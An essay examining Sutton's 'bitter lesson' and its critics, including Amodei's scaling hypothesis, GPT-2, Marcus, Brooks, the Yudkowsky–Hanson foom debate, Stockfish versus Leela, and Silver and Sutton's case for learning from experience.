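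Sutton thinks hand-built knowledge rarely works alongside scale, though in principle it could, because researchers who spend time on one have less for the other and become attached to their own approach. Specialised knowledge also tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

The examples support a preference for scalable methods better than they support leaving knowledge out altogether. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its evaluation of positions by hand, and Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. Sutton also chose the examples, and a fair count would include cases in which hand-built structure lasted. (Marcus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks are among those who dispute the lesson.)

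### Endless complexity

The essay's second point, which people quote less often, concerns researchers' attempts to give machines simple versions of human ideas about space, objects, other agents and symmetry. Sutton considers all of these part of an endlessly complex outside world, so whatever designers write down will be a small and crude selection. He argues that they should build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity" and leave the finding to the machine. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, which The Tech (2026) reported, Sutton described the goal as an agent design that "contains nothing specific to the world".

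This goes further than the historical argument. If Sutton is right about complexity, hand-built knowledge would be inadequate for the real world even if computers stopped improving.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a similar explanation of why larger models do better. He told Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that a tiny network learns that a sentence needs a noun and a verb, a larger one learns which nouns and verbs make sense together, and a still larger one can keep a paragraph coherent. He guesses that the patterns in language form a long tail, in which a few are very common and the frequency of the rest declines smoothly, but he calls this pure speculation.

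A made-up example shows what such a tail would mean for designers. Suppose there are a million patterns, and the *r*-th most common occurs in proportion to 1/*r*. The thousand most common patterns then make up 52% of occurrences, the top ten thousand 68% and the top hundred thousand 84%. Experts might write a thousand rules by hand and cover half of what happens. Each further 16 percentage points would take ten times as many rules. That is hopeless for a team of experts but possible for a learning system with ten times the resources. The patterns that experts can write down are also the most common ones, which a learner with plenty of data would pick up anyway.

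### Replacing hand-tuned settings in Atari agents

The Atari experiments by Hessel and colleagues provided some early evidence on whether general methods can replace hand-built knowledge. They tested each general method separately by taking the fully adaptive agent and replacing one component at a time with either the hand-tuned setting or nothing.

One of these settings is the discount factor γ, which makes a reward *k* steps away count for γ^k of its value. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. A low γ makes learning easier but leads the agent to neglect distant rewards.

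| Hand-tuned setting | Adaptive replacement | Replacement compared with hand-tuned setting | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat each action four times | Agent chooses how long to repeat each action | Almost as good | Progress levelled off early |
| Fixed discount factor | Training adjusts the discount factor | Slightly better | Very poor |
| Clip rewards to between −1 and 1 | Rescale values by the running average and spread of returns | Clearly worse | Very poor |
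| Shrink the screen, remove colour, stack four frames | Full-size colour screen and a network with memory | Better | Not tested |

Agents performed poorly when a constraint was removed without a replacement, so the adaptive agent still depended on methods that people had designed, though these were much less specific to Atari. The learned discount factor settled at different values in different games. In Robotank the agent learned to look ahead about 1,000 steps, while in Double Dunk it looked less far ahead as training went on.

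Clipping kept its advantage, probably because collecting rewards as often as possible is a good strategy in many Atari games. In several others, including Centipede, clipping left the agent stuck with a poor strategy.

The adaptive agent did worse than the hand-tuned one on only a few of the 28 control tasks. Its average score was also higher than that of an agent other researchers had tuned for those tasks. Hessel and colleagues compared only complete agents, so the results don't show which replacements carried over. Every reward already lay between 0 and 1, so clipping cannot have distorted the goal, and the hand-tuned agent's trouble must have had another cause. The researchers still had to remove one constraint, convolution, themselves, because the control tasks supply lists of numbers with no spatial layout.

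### The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis

Amodei reached a view close to Sutton's while working at OpenAI, and set it out in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which Amodei dates to 2017. It was still unpublished in August 2023, when Amodei described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*). Amodei restated it in February 2026 in a second interview, Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential*. The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter very little, and that results depend on seven things. In the 2026 version, five of them are:

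1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and the breadth of its distribution
4. the length of training
5. an objective that keeps producing improvement as training grows, such as predicting the next word or reaching a goal.

The other two concern numerical stability, which means keeping the numbers inside the network in a range where training works.

Amodei's 2023 list was slightly different. It included the number of parameters and symmetry, because an architecture that ignores the right symmetries will fail or be very inefficient. Amodei's example was convolution. The hypothesis therefore allowed at least one kind of built-in constraint, one that Sutton says designers should leave out.

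Amodei objects mainly to architectures that block the flow of information. Many language researchers used to rely on LSTMs, networks that read a text in order and carry forward a limited memory of it. Unlike a transformer, an LSTM cannot look back over the whole text. Amodei attributes the transformer's success to the removal of this obstacle, and expects an LSTM's scaling law to have a different slope from a transformer's. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* found no such difference in slope between architectures, although its experiments predate large transformers.

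### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

Amodei puts breadth of data on the list because of what he saw at OpenAI between GPT-1 and GPT-2, two early language models. GPT-1 was trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books, in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance, according to Hugging Face's *OpenAI GPT 1*. Amodei recalls that getting better at predicting this kind of text did not help much with other kinds. Models began to generalise when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from all over the internet. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, a rough form of linear regression for which it had no specific training.

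The GPT-2 paper, which Amodei co-wrote, offers a reason. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, start from the fact that a system for a single task only has to learn

p(output | input)

while a general system has to learn

p(output | input, task)

because the same paragraph calls for one output if the task is translation and another if it is summary. On the web, the text itself often states the task. An article may quote a politician in French, add that the remark "translates as" something, and give the English. A model can predict the end of that sentence well only if it can translate. The wider the range of text, the more tasks it demonstrates, and fantasy novels presumably demonstrate rather few.

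OpenAI used human judgement to choose the data, but left it out of the architecture. Radford and colleagues rejected Common Crawl, a much larger archive of the web, because so many of its pages were unintelligible. Instead they collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3, which left about 8 million documents.

Without further training, GPT-2 beat the previous best results on seven of eight benchmarks for predicting text. Its training data was broader than GPT-1's, but OpenAI also described it as having over ten times the parameters and over ten times the data. Radford and colleagues also trained a model of GPT-1's size on the new web text, which helps separate the effect of model size from that of the data. The table gives perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

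| Benchmark | Previous best | Web text, 117 million parameters (as GPT-1) | Web text, 1,542 million parameters (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 99.8 | 35.1 | 8.6 |
| WikiText-2 | 39.1 | 29.4 | 18.3 |
| Penn Treebank | 46.5 | 65.9 | 35.8 |
| WikiText-103 | 18.3 | 37.5 | 17.5 |
| One Billion Word | 21.8 | 75.2 | 42.2 |

The small model beat the previous best on LAMBADA and WikiText-2 and fell well short on the other three, so much of GPT-2's success came from its size. The effect of breadth is harder to judge because the comparison includes neither a model of the same size trained only on novels nor GPT-1. Amodei's account is plausible, but these numbers don't establish it.

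OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was over ten times larger than any earlier neural network. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the writer Gwern, reports that many observers, including Gwern, had expected this increase to bring diminishing returns and were surprised when it did not.

### Reinforcement learning as a second round

Amodei believes that reinforcement learning is now going through the same change. Developers first used it to train language models on narrow tasks such as competition mathematics, then added programming, and are now adding many other tasks. Amodei says that each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points to scores on mathematics contests, and that Anthropic sees this pattern on a wide variety of tasks. He expects broader training to produce broader generalisation, as it did for GPT-2, and reports that skills already carry over from tasks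 with verifiable rewards to tasks without them.

Patel objected that companies build special practice environments to teach models to use Excel or a web browser, which a system that learned as people do would not need. Amodei replied that the purpose is to give the model varied experience, and that nobody is trying to cover every skill. A direct test would measure whether models get better at unfamiliar software as developers add environments for other software. Amodei gave no such figures, and Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law to match the one for text prediction.

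### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. Compute will keep getting cheaper and more plentiful.
2. Search and learning keep improving with more compute, while hand-built knowledge stops helping or gets in the way.
3. The real world contains far more useful patterns than designers could ever write down.
4. Training on broad data with a suitable objective finds these patterns, including ones that carry over to new tasks.
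5. Developers can get enough varied data and enough training signals.
6. The aim is a system that works across the real world in the long run, and a better system for one problem today is worth less.

Designers should therefore build in general methods of search and learning that assume little about particular domains, and put most of their effort into scale.

Premises 1 to 5 are empirical, and premise 6 is a choice of goal. The conclusion has to be "few" assumptions because the no free lunch theorem rules out "none".

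Sutton's historical argument rests on cheap compute, but part of the recent growth in compute comes from higher spending. In November 2024 Amodei put the cost of a leading model at roughly $1 billion and expected companies to be aiming for $100 billion computing clusters by 2027. Spending cannot grow a hundredfold many times over. If compute stopped growing, Sutton's reasoning would make human knowledge attractive again, since it is one of the few ways to make progress with a fixed amount of compute.

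Data may run short first. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a model's size to a telescope's aperture and the amount of unique data to the exposure time. Either can bring out finer detail, so one can partly make up for the other. Amodei instead compares scaling to a chemical reaction, which stops when any one ingredient runs out. He still expects developers to get around a data shortage by generating more, and cites AlphaGo Zero's self-play. However, AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go to generate and score its games. Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

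Amodei estimates that a person encounters hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, whereas a language model trains on trillions. He calls this gap a puzzle and suggests that evolution gives people much of what a model must learn starting from random weights. If he is right, built-in structure in the human brain saves an enormous amount of data. Scale could still replace such structure where data are plentiful, as they are for text, but it would be a poor substitute where each example is expensive to collect.

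Premise 3 can be true even if the world also has simple regularities worth building in, such as Nim's parity rule, which Zhou and Riis's program failed to learn. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts two hypotheses. The first, Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, is that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, and will stay so because the world grows more complex as compute grows. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that an agent is limited in this way whatever its capacity, because it is part of the environment. The second, the platonic representation hypothesis, is that large models trained on different data are converging on the same underlying description of reality.

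The big world hypothesis supports Sutton's advice but is a problem for Amodei's. If no model can represent the whole world, one that stops learning after training will go out of date, however large it is. This is why Sutton and Javed want agents that never stop learning. In a separate interview, Sutton told Patel that he also rejects language models because they mimic people. The platonic hypothesis is more favorable to large trained models, but it also implies that the world has a common structure, parts of which designers might already know.

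The evidence for premise 4 is mostly extrapolation. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that nobody had a satisfying explanation of why scaling works, and that a model's average prediction error was far easier to forecast than when it would learn arithmetic. Next-word prediction might also be the wrong objective. Most words in a program are routine, and the few that determine whether it works could have too little influence on training. In that case, Amodei would fall back on reinforcement learning, which is slower and requires someone to design the rewards, bringing back some of the human design that scale was supposed to replace.

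Someone who accepts the first five premises may still have a different goal from the one in premise 6. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), LeCun and co-authors agree with the bitter lesson but still favour specialist systems. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but they think the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) found something similar when AI agents designed systems to monitor the condition of machines. Toolkits and instructions written by human experts did not improve the agents' results on average, as Sutton would predict. But the designs that the agents fitted to each machine performed better than their general-purpose ones.

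## The case for building structure in

Sutton's critics accept that learning and cheap computation matter, but they argue that designers still have to supply much of a system's structure, and that even AlphaZero relies on such structure more than people usually acknowledge. Gary Marcus argued this from cognitive science, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks from engineering practice. Computer chess has been a long-running test of their claim.

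### What AlphaZero's success depended on

DeepMind titled its paper on AlphaGo Zero "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge", but Marcus disputes that the program did without such knowledge. The team built in the rules, board layout, convolution and tree search rather than having the program learn them from play. The team also knew Go well, and coauthor Fan Hui was a European champion. Knowledge of the game shaped smaller decisions, such as whether to exploit the symmetry of the board.

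The argument then turns on a comparison with the agent that DeepMind built for Atari games in 2015. This agent received only the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. It had no rules, no representation designed for a particular game and no tree search, so it was closer to a blank slate than AlphaGo Zero. Marcus reasons as follows:

1. The Atari agent had less built-in structure than AlphaGo Zero.
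2. The Atari agent could not have mastered Go without changes.
3. AlphaGo Zero's strength at Go therefore comes partly from its extra structure.

The first step is documented, but the second is an inference. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari agent on Go and never reported the failure, but he gives no evidence. Even if the second step is true, the two programs differed in many ways, so a failure at Go would not show which missing component was responsible. Removing one component at a time is a better test.

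Researchers have since come close to removing tree search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes a chess program with up to 270 million parameters that does no explicit search when it plays. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. However, it learned by imitating the evaluations of Stockfish, which does search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, the open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They found that its network represents good future moves internally, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. A network can therefore learn some look-ahead, but Leela's training games also came from a program with a tree search. Neither result shows that a program can become this strong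 when search plays no part in its training, so Marcus's point about search stands.

Sutton could accept all of this, because search is one of the two general methods that *The Bitter Lesson* recommends. He sees tree search as a way to use more computation, while Marcus considers it innate structure. The rules of the game are a clearer case of specific knowledge, and on these the evidence now weighs against Marcus. He expected a system for both Atari and board games to need more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's programs had. MuZero later played both with one algorithm, which kept the tree search but learned a substitute for the rules.

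Marcus also objects to generalising from board games. DeepMind's strategy was to succeed at a task and then remove as much structure as possible. Marcus argues that the minimum structure needed for one category of task is weak evidence of what others need. Go has no hidden information or chance, while the board game Diplomacy requires players to form alliances and so work out what others want. He expects each kind of problem to need its own structure, such as operations on sentence trees for language and basic geometry for three-dimensional scenes.

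### Infants, animals and the ten elements

The opposite strategy is to start from what people and animals have at birth. Marcus cites experiments in which newborns distinguished speech from matched artificial sounds, and fetuses late in pregnancy distinguished upright faces from inverted ones. Newly hatched chicks can tell the movement of living things from other movement. Deaf children have invented languages with nobody to copy. The basic structure of a newborn's brain develops even without synaptic transmission, the main route by which experience reaches the brain.

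He adds that evolution might build in an ability that an animal could learn, because learning it can be too dangerous. A young ibex learning to walk on a cliff could die from a fall. A robot could learn to walk from experience, but it helps if it can already walk when it leaves the factory.

In a debate with Yann LeCun in October 2017, Marcus proposed ten elements that AI systems might need from the start:

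- representations of objects
- structured representations like those of algebra
- operations on variables, which apply whatever value the variable takes
- a distinction between a type and an instance of it, such as dogs in general and one particular dog
- ways to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and individuals that persist over time
- a sense of what one can do with an object
- continuity in space and time
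- causality
- translational invariance, which convolution approximates
- the ability to weigh costs against benefits.

Marcus later regretted leaving time off his list. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, whose work supplied part of the list, thinks infants have at least six core systems, covering objects, agents, social beings, number and two kinds of geometry. She doubts there are many more, because an infant with too many systems would struggle to choose which to use.

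LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus finds this odd because LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, wrote in 1989 that generalisation improves as designers build in more knowledge of the task.

The experiments on infants and animals are good evidence that evolution supplies a lot of structure. Extending that conclusion to AI is an inference, as Marcus acknowledges. He calls the positive half of his argument the weaker one and knows of no systematic search for innate knowledge that would help across many kinds of problem. He also concedes that nobody knows exactly what machinery humans are born with, or how much of it is specific to one domain, so engineers can't simply copy it.

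Large language models are the main evidence against the list. They start from random weights, and their designers did not build in objects, causality or costs and benefits. Yet training on text has produced systems that can discuss all three and write working software. Some advocates of scale add that training does for a model what evolution did for people. Marcus had already rejected this argument, saying that calling evolution a form of learning stretches the word to cover every kind of change, and that evolution is a way of building in prior knowledge. He may be right about the word, but the practical question is whether designers have to specify the structure themselves, and for text they mostly did not.

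Nativists can still point out that models need much more text than people do. If innate structure explains the difference, as Amodei suggests, the case for Marcus's list is strongest where data are scarce or mistakes have serious consequences.

### Brooks on human effort and total cost

Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* in 2019, a week after Sutton's essay appeared. He mainly argues that scaling moves human design work into the choice of architecture, the training set-up and the data, rather than removing it from AI.

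One of Brooks's examples is a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make this error, because in the United States stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network couldn't rely on color because the color a camera records depends on the lighting as well as the object. People correct for lighting automatically, an ability called color constancy. An engineer could build a stage into the network that makes the same correction, or could collect and label enough images for the network to learn it. Brooks thinks the second option builds in knowledge just as much as the first, and he calls it "sleight of hand" to say that humans are no longer involved.

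Brooks is right that human work moves elsewhere rather than disappearing, but some kinds of work are more reusable than others. A color-correction stage helps only with vision, whereas OpenAI's choice of web pages for GPT-2 helped the model with translation, summaries and many other tasks. Sutton's advice is about which kind of effort keeps improving results as compute grows, so showing that effort is still necessary doesn't refute it.

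Brooks's point about convolution is stronger. Convolution builds in the fact that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, and Brooks thinks that making a network learn this would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. He gives no measurement, but experiments on built-in symmetry can test whether such savings persist in large networks. A reader commenting on the essay points out that designers need constraints that rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, and that it is rarely obvious how to write them.

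The rest of the essay is about cost. Brooks argues that:

- a person may need a handful of examples where a network needs millions or billions
- only very large companies can pay for the biggest training runs
- a self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts, 125 times as much as a human brain
- some computer architects put the doubling time for computation on a chip at 20 years, up from one
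- special-purpose chips save power but tie the hardware to one kind of network.

Brooks was right that universities could not keep up with the cost of leading models, but the slowdown in chips has not stopped the growth of training compute, partly because companies have spent far more than he thought sustainable. A company can spread the cost of training over millions of users, whereas every robot or car has to carry its own computer and power supply. The case for built-in structure is therefore stronger for robots than for chatbots when judged by the total cost of a solution, the measure Brooks prefers.

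### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the number of parts

How much designers must build in also depends on how many different parts a general intelligence needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this as part of their debate over "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of a debate with Hanson. As he recalls it, Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge of each domain and on specialised components from many companies, and doubted that architecture mattered as much. AlphaGo Zero discarded human Go knowledge, merged AlphaGo's two networks into one, and became the strongest version yet. Yudkowsky grants that it is not a general AI and that Go is a closed system suited to self-play,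 but he thinks the simpler program should not have won if even narrow skills needed many specialised components.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, widely useful tool, like sorting algorithms or linear regression. Computer science already had many such tools, some of them superhuman, and together they had not produced anything like human-level AI. Software that handles a broad range of problems usually combines simple tools in very complicated ways. The number of parts in a Go program is therefore weak evidence of how many a system would need to do all the tasks in an economy. Hanson said the best evidence would come from systems that were both strong and broad, and in 2017 the human brain was arguably the only example.

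On AlphaGo Zero alone, Hanson had the better argument, because success in one narrow category doesn't settle what other categories require, as Marcus also argues. Language models are much closer to the evidence Hanson asked for, and they mostly favour Yudkowsky. A transformer repeats one layer design many times, and the same network handles law, cooking and programming. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, makes a similar comparison with Cyc, a long project to hand-code common-sense knowledge into a computer. It judges that Yudkowsky was obviously right to dismiss Cyc, since modern language models do far more and need nothing from it.

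Hanson may still be right that broad competence is complicated. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody has a simple description of what they do. But the model learned that complexity, so designers did not have to write it. This is close to Sutton's own view that the world is endlessly complex.

The result is less clear for foom itself. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that large, sudden innovations that greatly improve a system's performance could change his mind. The scaling of language models has depended on simple designs, as Yudkowsky expected, but much of the improvement came from steadily adding compute and data rather than from the sudden innovations Hanson described.

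### Leela and Stockfish

Leela began in January 2018, with volunteers' computers playing its training games. By June 2025 they had played more than 2.5 billion games. In 2019 and early 2020 Leela beat Stockfish in two finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading tournament for chess programs.

Breunig argues against Sutton in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* by describing how Stockfish's developers then borrowed the idea of a neural network from Leela, put a far smaller one inside their specialised search, and "crushed Leela overnight". The match results are less dramatic, as the table of selected 100-game TCEC finals shows. The later scores are from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

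| Season | How Stockfish evaluated positions | Opponent | Stockfish's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Hand-written formula | Leela | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| January–April 2020 | Hand-written formula | Leela | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| May–July 2020 | Hand-written formula | Leela | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| August–October 2020 | Mainly a small network | Leela | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| August–November 2022 | Mainly a small network | Leela | 58.5 | 41.5 |
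| August–October 2023 | Network only | Leela | 52 | 48 |
| June–September 2025 | Network only | Leela | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| January–April 2026 | Network only | Reckless | 59 | 41 |

Stockfish regained the title in July 2020, a month before its developers added the network. Its hand-written evaluation and specialised search were therefore enough to beat Leela, which is better evidence for built-in structure than the usual story. The network then made Stockfish much stronger. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of about 93 Elo points over the old version in 60,000 fast games, a score of 63%. The margin over Leela in the next final was only slightly larger than before, perhaps because Leela was improving too. Stockfish has now won twelve seasons in a row, and in 2026 Leela did not reach the final.

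The small network's design came from shogi, where Yu Nasu introduced it in 2018. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a first layer with an on-off input for every combination of a king's square and another piece's type, colour and square. An extra input for each king square, left over from shogi, brings the total to 64 × 641 = 41,024 inputs. Each input has 256 weights, so the first layer has about 10.5 million weights, while the remaining layers have only about 17,000.

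This layout suits a program that searches tens of millions of positions a second. When a knight moves, one input switches off and another switches on for each king, so the program updates each king's running total by subtracting one set of 256 weights and adding another. It recomputes a total from scratch only when a king moves. The layout also builds in some chess knowledge by letting the value of every piece depend on where the king stands.

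Leela's strongest convolutional network, from December 2021, had 194.5 million parameters, about 18 times as many as Stockfish's first network, not the "hundreds" that Breunig mentions. The difference in computation is much greater. Leela's network took about 12 billion arithmetic operations to evaluate a position, and Stockfish's took roughly 36,000 after an ordinary move. Stockfish uses the computation it saves to search many more positions.

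So far this favours structure, but in August 2023 Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation that programmers had spent years refining. It was eventually about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*. In Marcus's terms, the developers removed innate knowledge of good play and kept innate algorithms and representations.

Stockfish's developers have since designed more inputs. Stockfish 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19, the 2026 release, dropped some of these as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Each release gained more than 40 Elo points in some tests, though other changes contributed too. A network from Leela, Stockfish's rival, scored all of the hundreds of billions of positions used to train Stockfish 19. The specialist system at the top of computer chess therefore learns from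 a descendant of AlphaZero, so its success is as much an argument for large-scale self-play as against it.

Leela's developers have also changed which constraints they build in. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) argues for transformers because convolutions have a short reach, while a transformer can relate any two squares directly. The first transformer version had less than half the parameters of the best convolutional network and was about as strong.

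The Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) developers then added structure made for chess. Their *Transformer Progress* (2024) describes giving the network an adjustable number for every pair of squares, which sets how strongly the two are linked. Squares a bishop's move apart can then count as close, however far apart they are on the board. This made the network play as though it were 50% larger. Next, the developers had the network generate these numbers afresh for each position, since pawns may block a line in one position and leave it open in another. This gave a further gain equivalent to a 50% increase in size, and slowed the network by only 10%. By February 2024, with some further changes, Leela's network was 270 Elo points stronger than the convolutional one when choosing moves without search, and had slightly fewer parameters.

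The developers gave the network a place to store relations between squares but did not tell it how the pieces move. Training filled in patterns that match the moves of rooks, bishops and knights, although one pattern was slightly wrong and included a square that a knight could not reach. This design is a soft constraint of the kind Wilson recommends. It also bears on Marcus's expectation that AlphaZero would do worse without convolution or something with a similar function. Leela improved at chess without convolution, but its developers had replaced it with another kind of structure.

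Breunig concludes that Stockfish succeeded by not treating compute as the main way to improve. That is true of its network, which is small enough to run on a phone, but less true of the whole program, which can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Like Deep Blue, Stockfish combines human design with an enormous amount of search, and its search rules are useless outside chess and closely related games. The tournament results also don't settle Sutton's prediction about the long run, which would require comparing how much each program gains as its compute increases.

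## The case for learning from experience instead of human data

Sutton and his critics argue mainly about what designers should put into a system's architecture. Others focus on the training data, and think AlphaZero's method was right but its environment was too small. AlphaZero became superhuman by learning from its own games, and it stayed narrow because games were all it had to learn from. Language models learned from an enormous range of human writing, which makes them broad but ties them to what people already know.

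*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, April 2025) argues for learning from experience instead of human data. The paper uses "experience" to mean data that an agent generates by acting in an environment and observing what happens. David Silver, who was first author on both AlphaZero papers, was once Sutton's student.

### The limits of human data

Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people can make one system competent at a huge variety of tasks, but they doubt that imitation alone can make it superhuman at mathematics, programming or science. Developers have used, or will soon have used, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and existing text doesn't contain theorems that nobody has proved yet. Silver and Sutton also thought that progress from human data alone was slowing. That claim now looks weaker, because OpenAI's models have kept getting better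 at predicting text.

Human data also contain human mistakes. A system that learned to reason from the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned from those of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent has to do the same. On this view, choosing a human dataset works much like a built-in constraint, since it biases a system toward the concepts people already have.

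They instead want data that improve as the agent improves. AlphaZero gets such data from self-play, because its opponent is always as strong as it is. A strong agent soon outgrows a fixed method of generating synthetic examples, because the examples don't improve with the agent.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a program can check every step. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

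AlphaProof generated roughly 1,000 proofs for every human one, so it is a good example of experience supplying more data than humans did. It is weaker evidence about learning in the real world, because the proof checker gave it fast, reliable feedback, as the rules of the game did for AlphaZero. Sutton later drew this distinction, telling Patel in September 2025 that finding a proof is close to standard planning because it means working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned".

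Starting from human data doesn't always limit a system to human-level performance. AlphaGo started from human games and still beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero later succeeded without them, which shows that they were unnecessary in Go, where a program can play millions of games quickly and at low cost. Its success is much weaker evidence about tasks in which every attempt is slow or expensive.

### Streams, actions and rewards

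According to Silver and Sutton, agents like AlphaZero "did not leap the gap" between simulation and reality. In simulation, these agents solved closed problems with one exact reward, while real problems are open-ended and have many rewards that seem vague. Language models crossed that gap by copying people, but in doing so lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton propose four changes meant to combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's capacity for discovery.

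One proposed change is continual learning. A chatbot typically carries little or nothing over from one conversation to the next, whereas the proposed agents would keep adapting over a single stream of actions and observations lasting months or years. A health assistant connected to a wearable device could follow someone's sleep and diet for months and recommend things that bring no immediate benefit but help later.

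Besides exchanging text with a user, agents would run code, operate a computer through the same interface as a person, and control equipment such as telescopes or a laboratory's robotic arm.

The proposal on rewards is the most important for AlphaZero's method. Developers usually train language models on the opinions of human raters, who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. An agent trained this way can't discover a good strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer a grounded reward, which measures the consequences of the agent's actions. An expert reading a cake recipe can only guess at the result, but someone who eats the cake can report whether it was tasty. That report is still a human judgement, but it is grounded because it measures a consequence of following the recipe. Other grounded signals include exam results, profit, energy consumption and carbon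 dioxide levels.

No single signal captures everything a user might ask for, so they suggest learning the reward too. A neural network would take in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, and output one number. For a user who wants to get fitter, a simple version might be

reward = a × (hours of sleep) + b × (steps taken) − c × (resting heart rate)

The agent changes its behaviour to increase this number, while a second process changes a, b and c to increase the user's reported satisfaction. Suppose the agent raises the step count by recommending midnight walks, and the user complains of being tired. The second process would then give sleep more weight. In this way, a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning from experience.

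The last change is to planning. An agent in the real world would learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions, instead of relying on exact rules as AlphaZero's search does. It would keep correcting the model as new observations came in. For example, the health assistant could predict how suggesting a gym would affect the user's heart rate before making the suggestion.

These proposals replace much of the human data but still need plenty of human design, because people must choose the sensors, the learning algorithm and the form of the reward. Grounded rewards can also be slow to arrive. AlphaZero got a clear result at the end of each short game, while a student of Spanish might take a few exams a year. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that acting in the physical world takes time and think this may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself, but it would also slow the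 learning they recommend.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Simulation is one way to gain experience faster. A robot making one attempt a minute, nonstop, would need 84 years to match the 44 million games of chess that AlphaZero played in nine hours. Silver has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which says it plans to train agents in simulations by reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes his departure from DeepMind in January 2026 and his goal of an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that works out the foundations of all knowledge for itself.

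Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) calls this the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Amodei said a single leading language model cost about as much in 2024, so learning from experience hasn't removed the need for scale. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that Google would supply the computing infrastructure, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

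In September, six senior recruits took the title of cofounder. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. As of early December 2026, Ineffable appears to have published no results, so the evidence for its approach still comes from its founder's and staff's earlier achievements in games and other closed problems.

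### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton doubt that any simulator can stand in for the world. Their reason is the big world hypothesis, that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Javed presented it in a 2023 talk, and he and Sutton published it in 2024. According to a summary of the talk by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, such an agent can't represent the value of every situation or the best action in each. Whatever it learns is an approximation, and Javed and Sutton conclude that the agent must keep updating what it has learned.

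A small example shows how that conclusion can hold even in a world that stays the same. Suppose the world is the curve y = x², the agent moves slowly from x = 0 to x = 10, and it can only predict y with a straight line. The best single line for the whole journey is wrong by up to 16.7. If the agent instead refits its line for each stretch of length 1, which researchers call tracking, it is never wrong by more than 0.17. Although the curve never changes, the agent benefits from continued learning because it is too simple to represent the whole curve and can use its limited capacity on the part where it is now.

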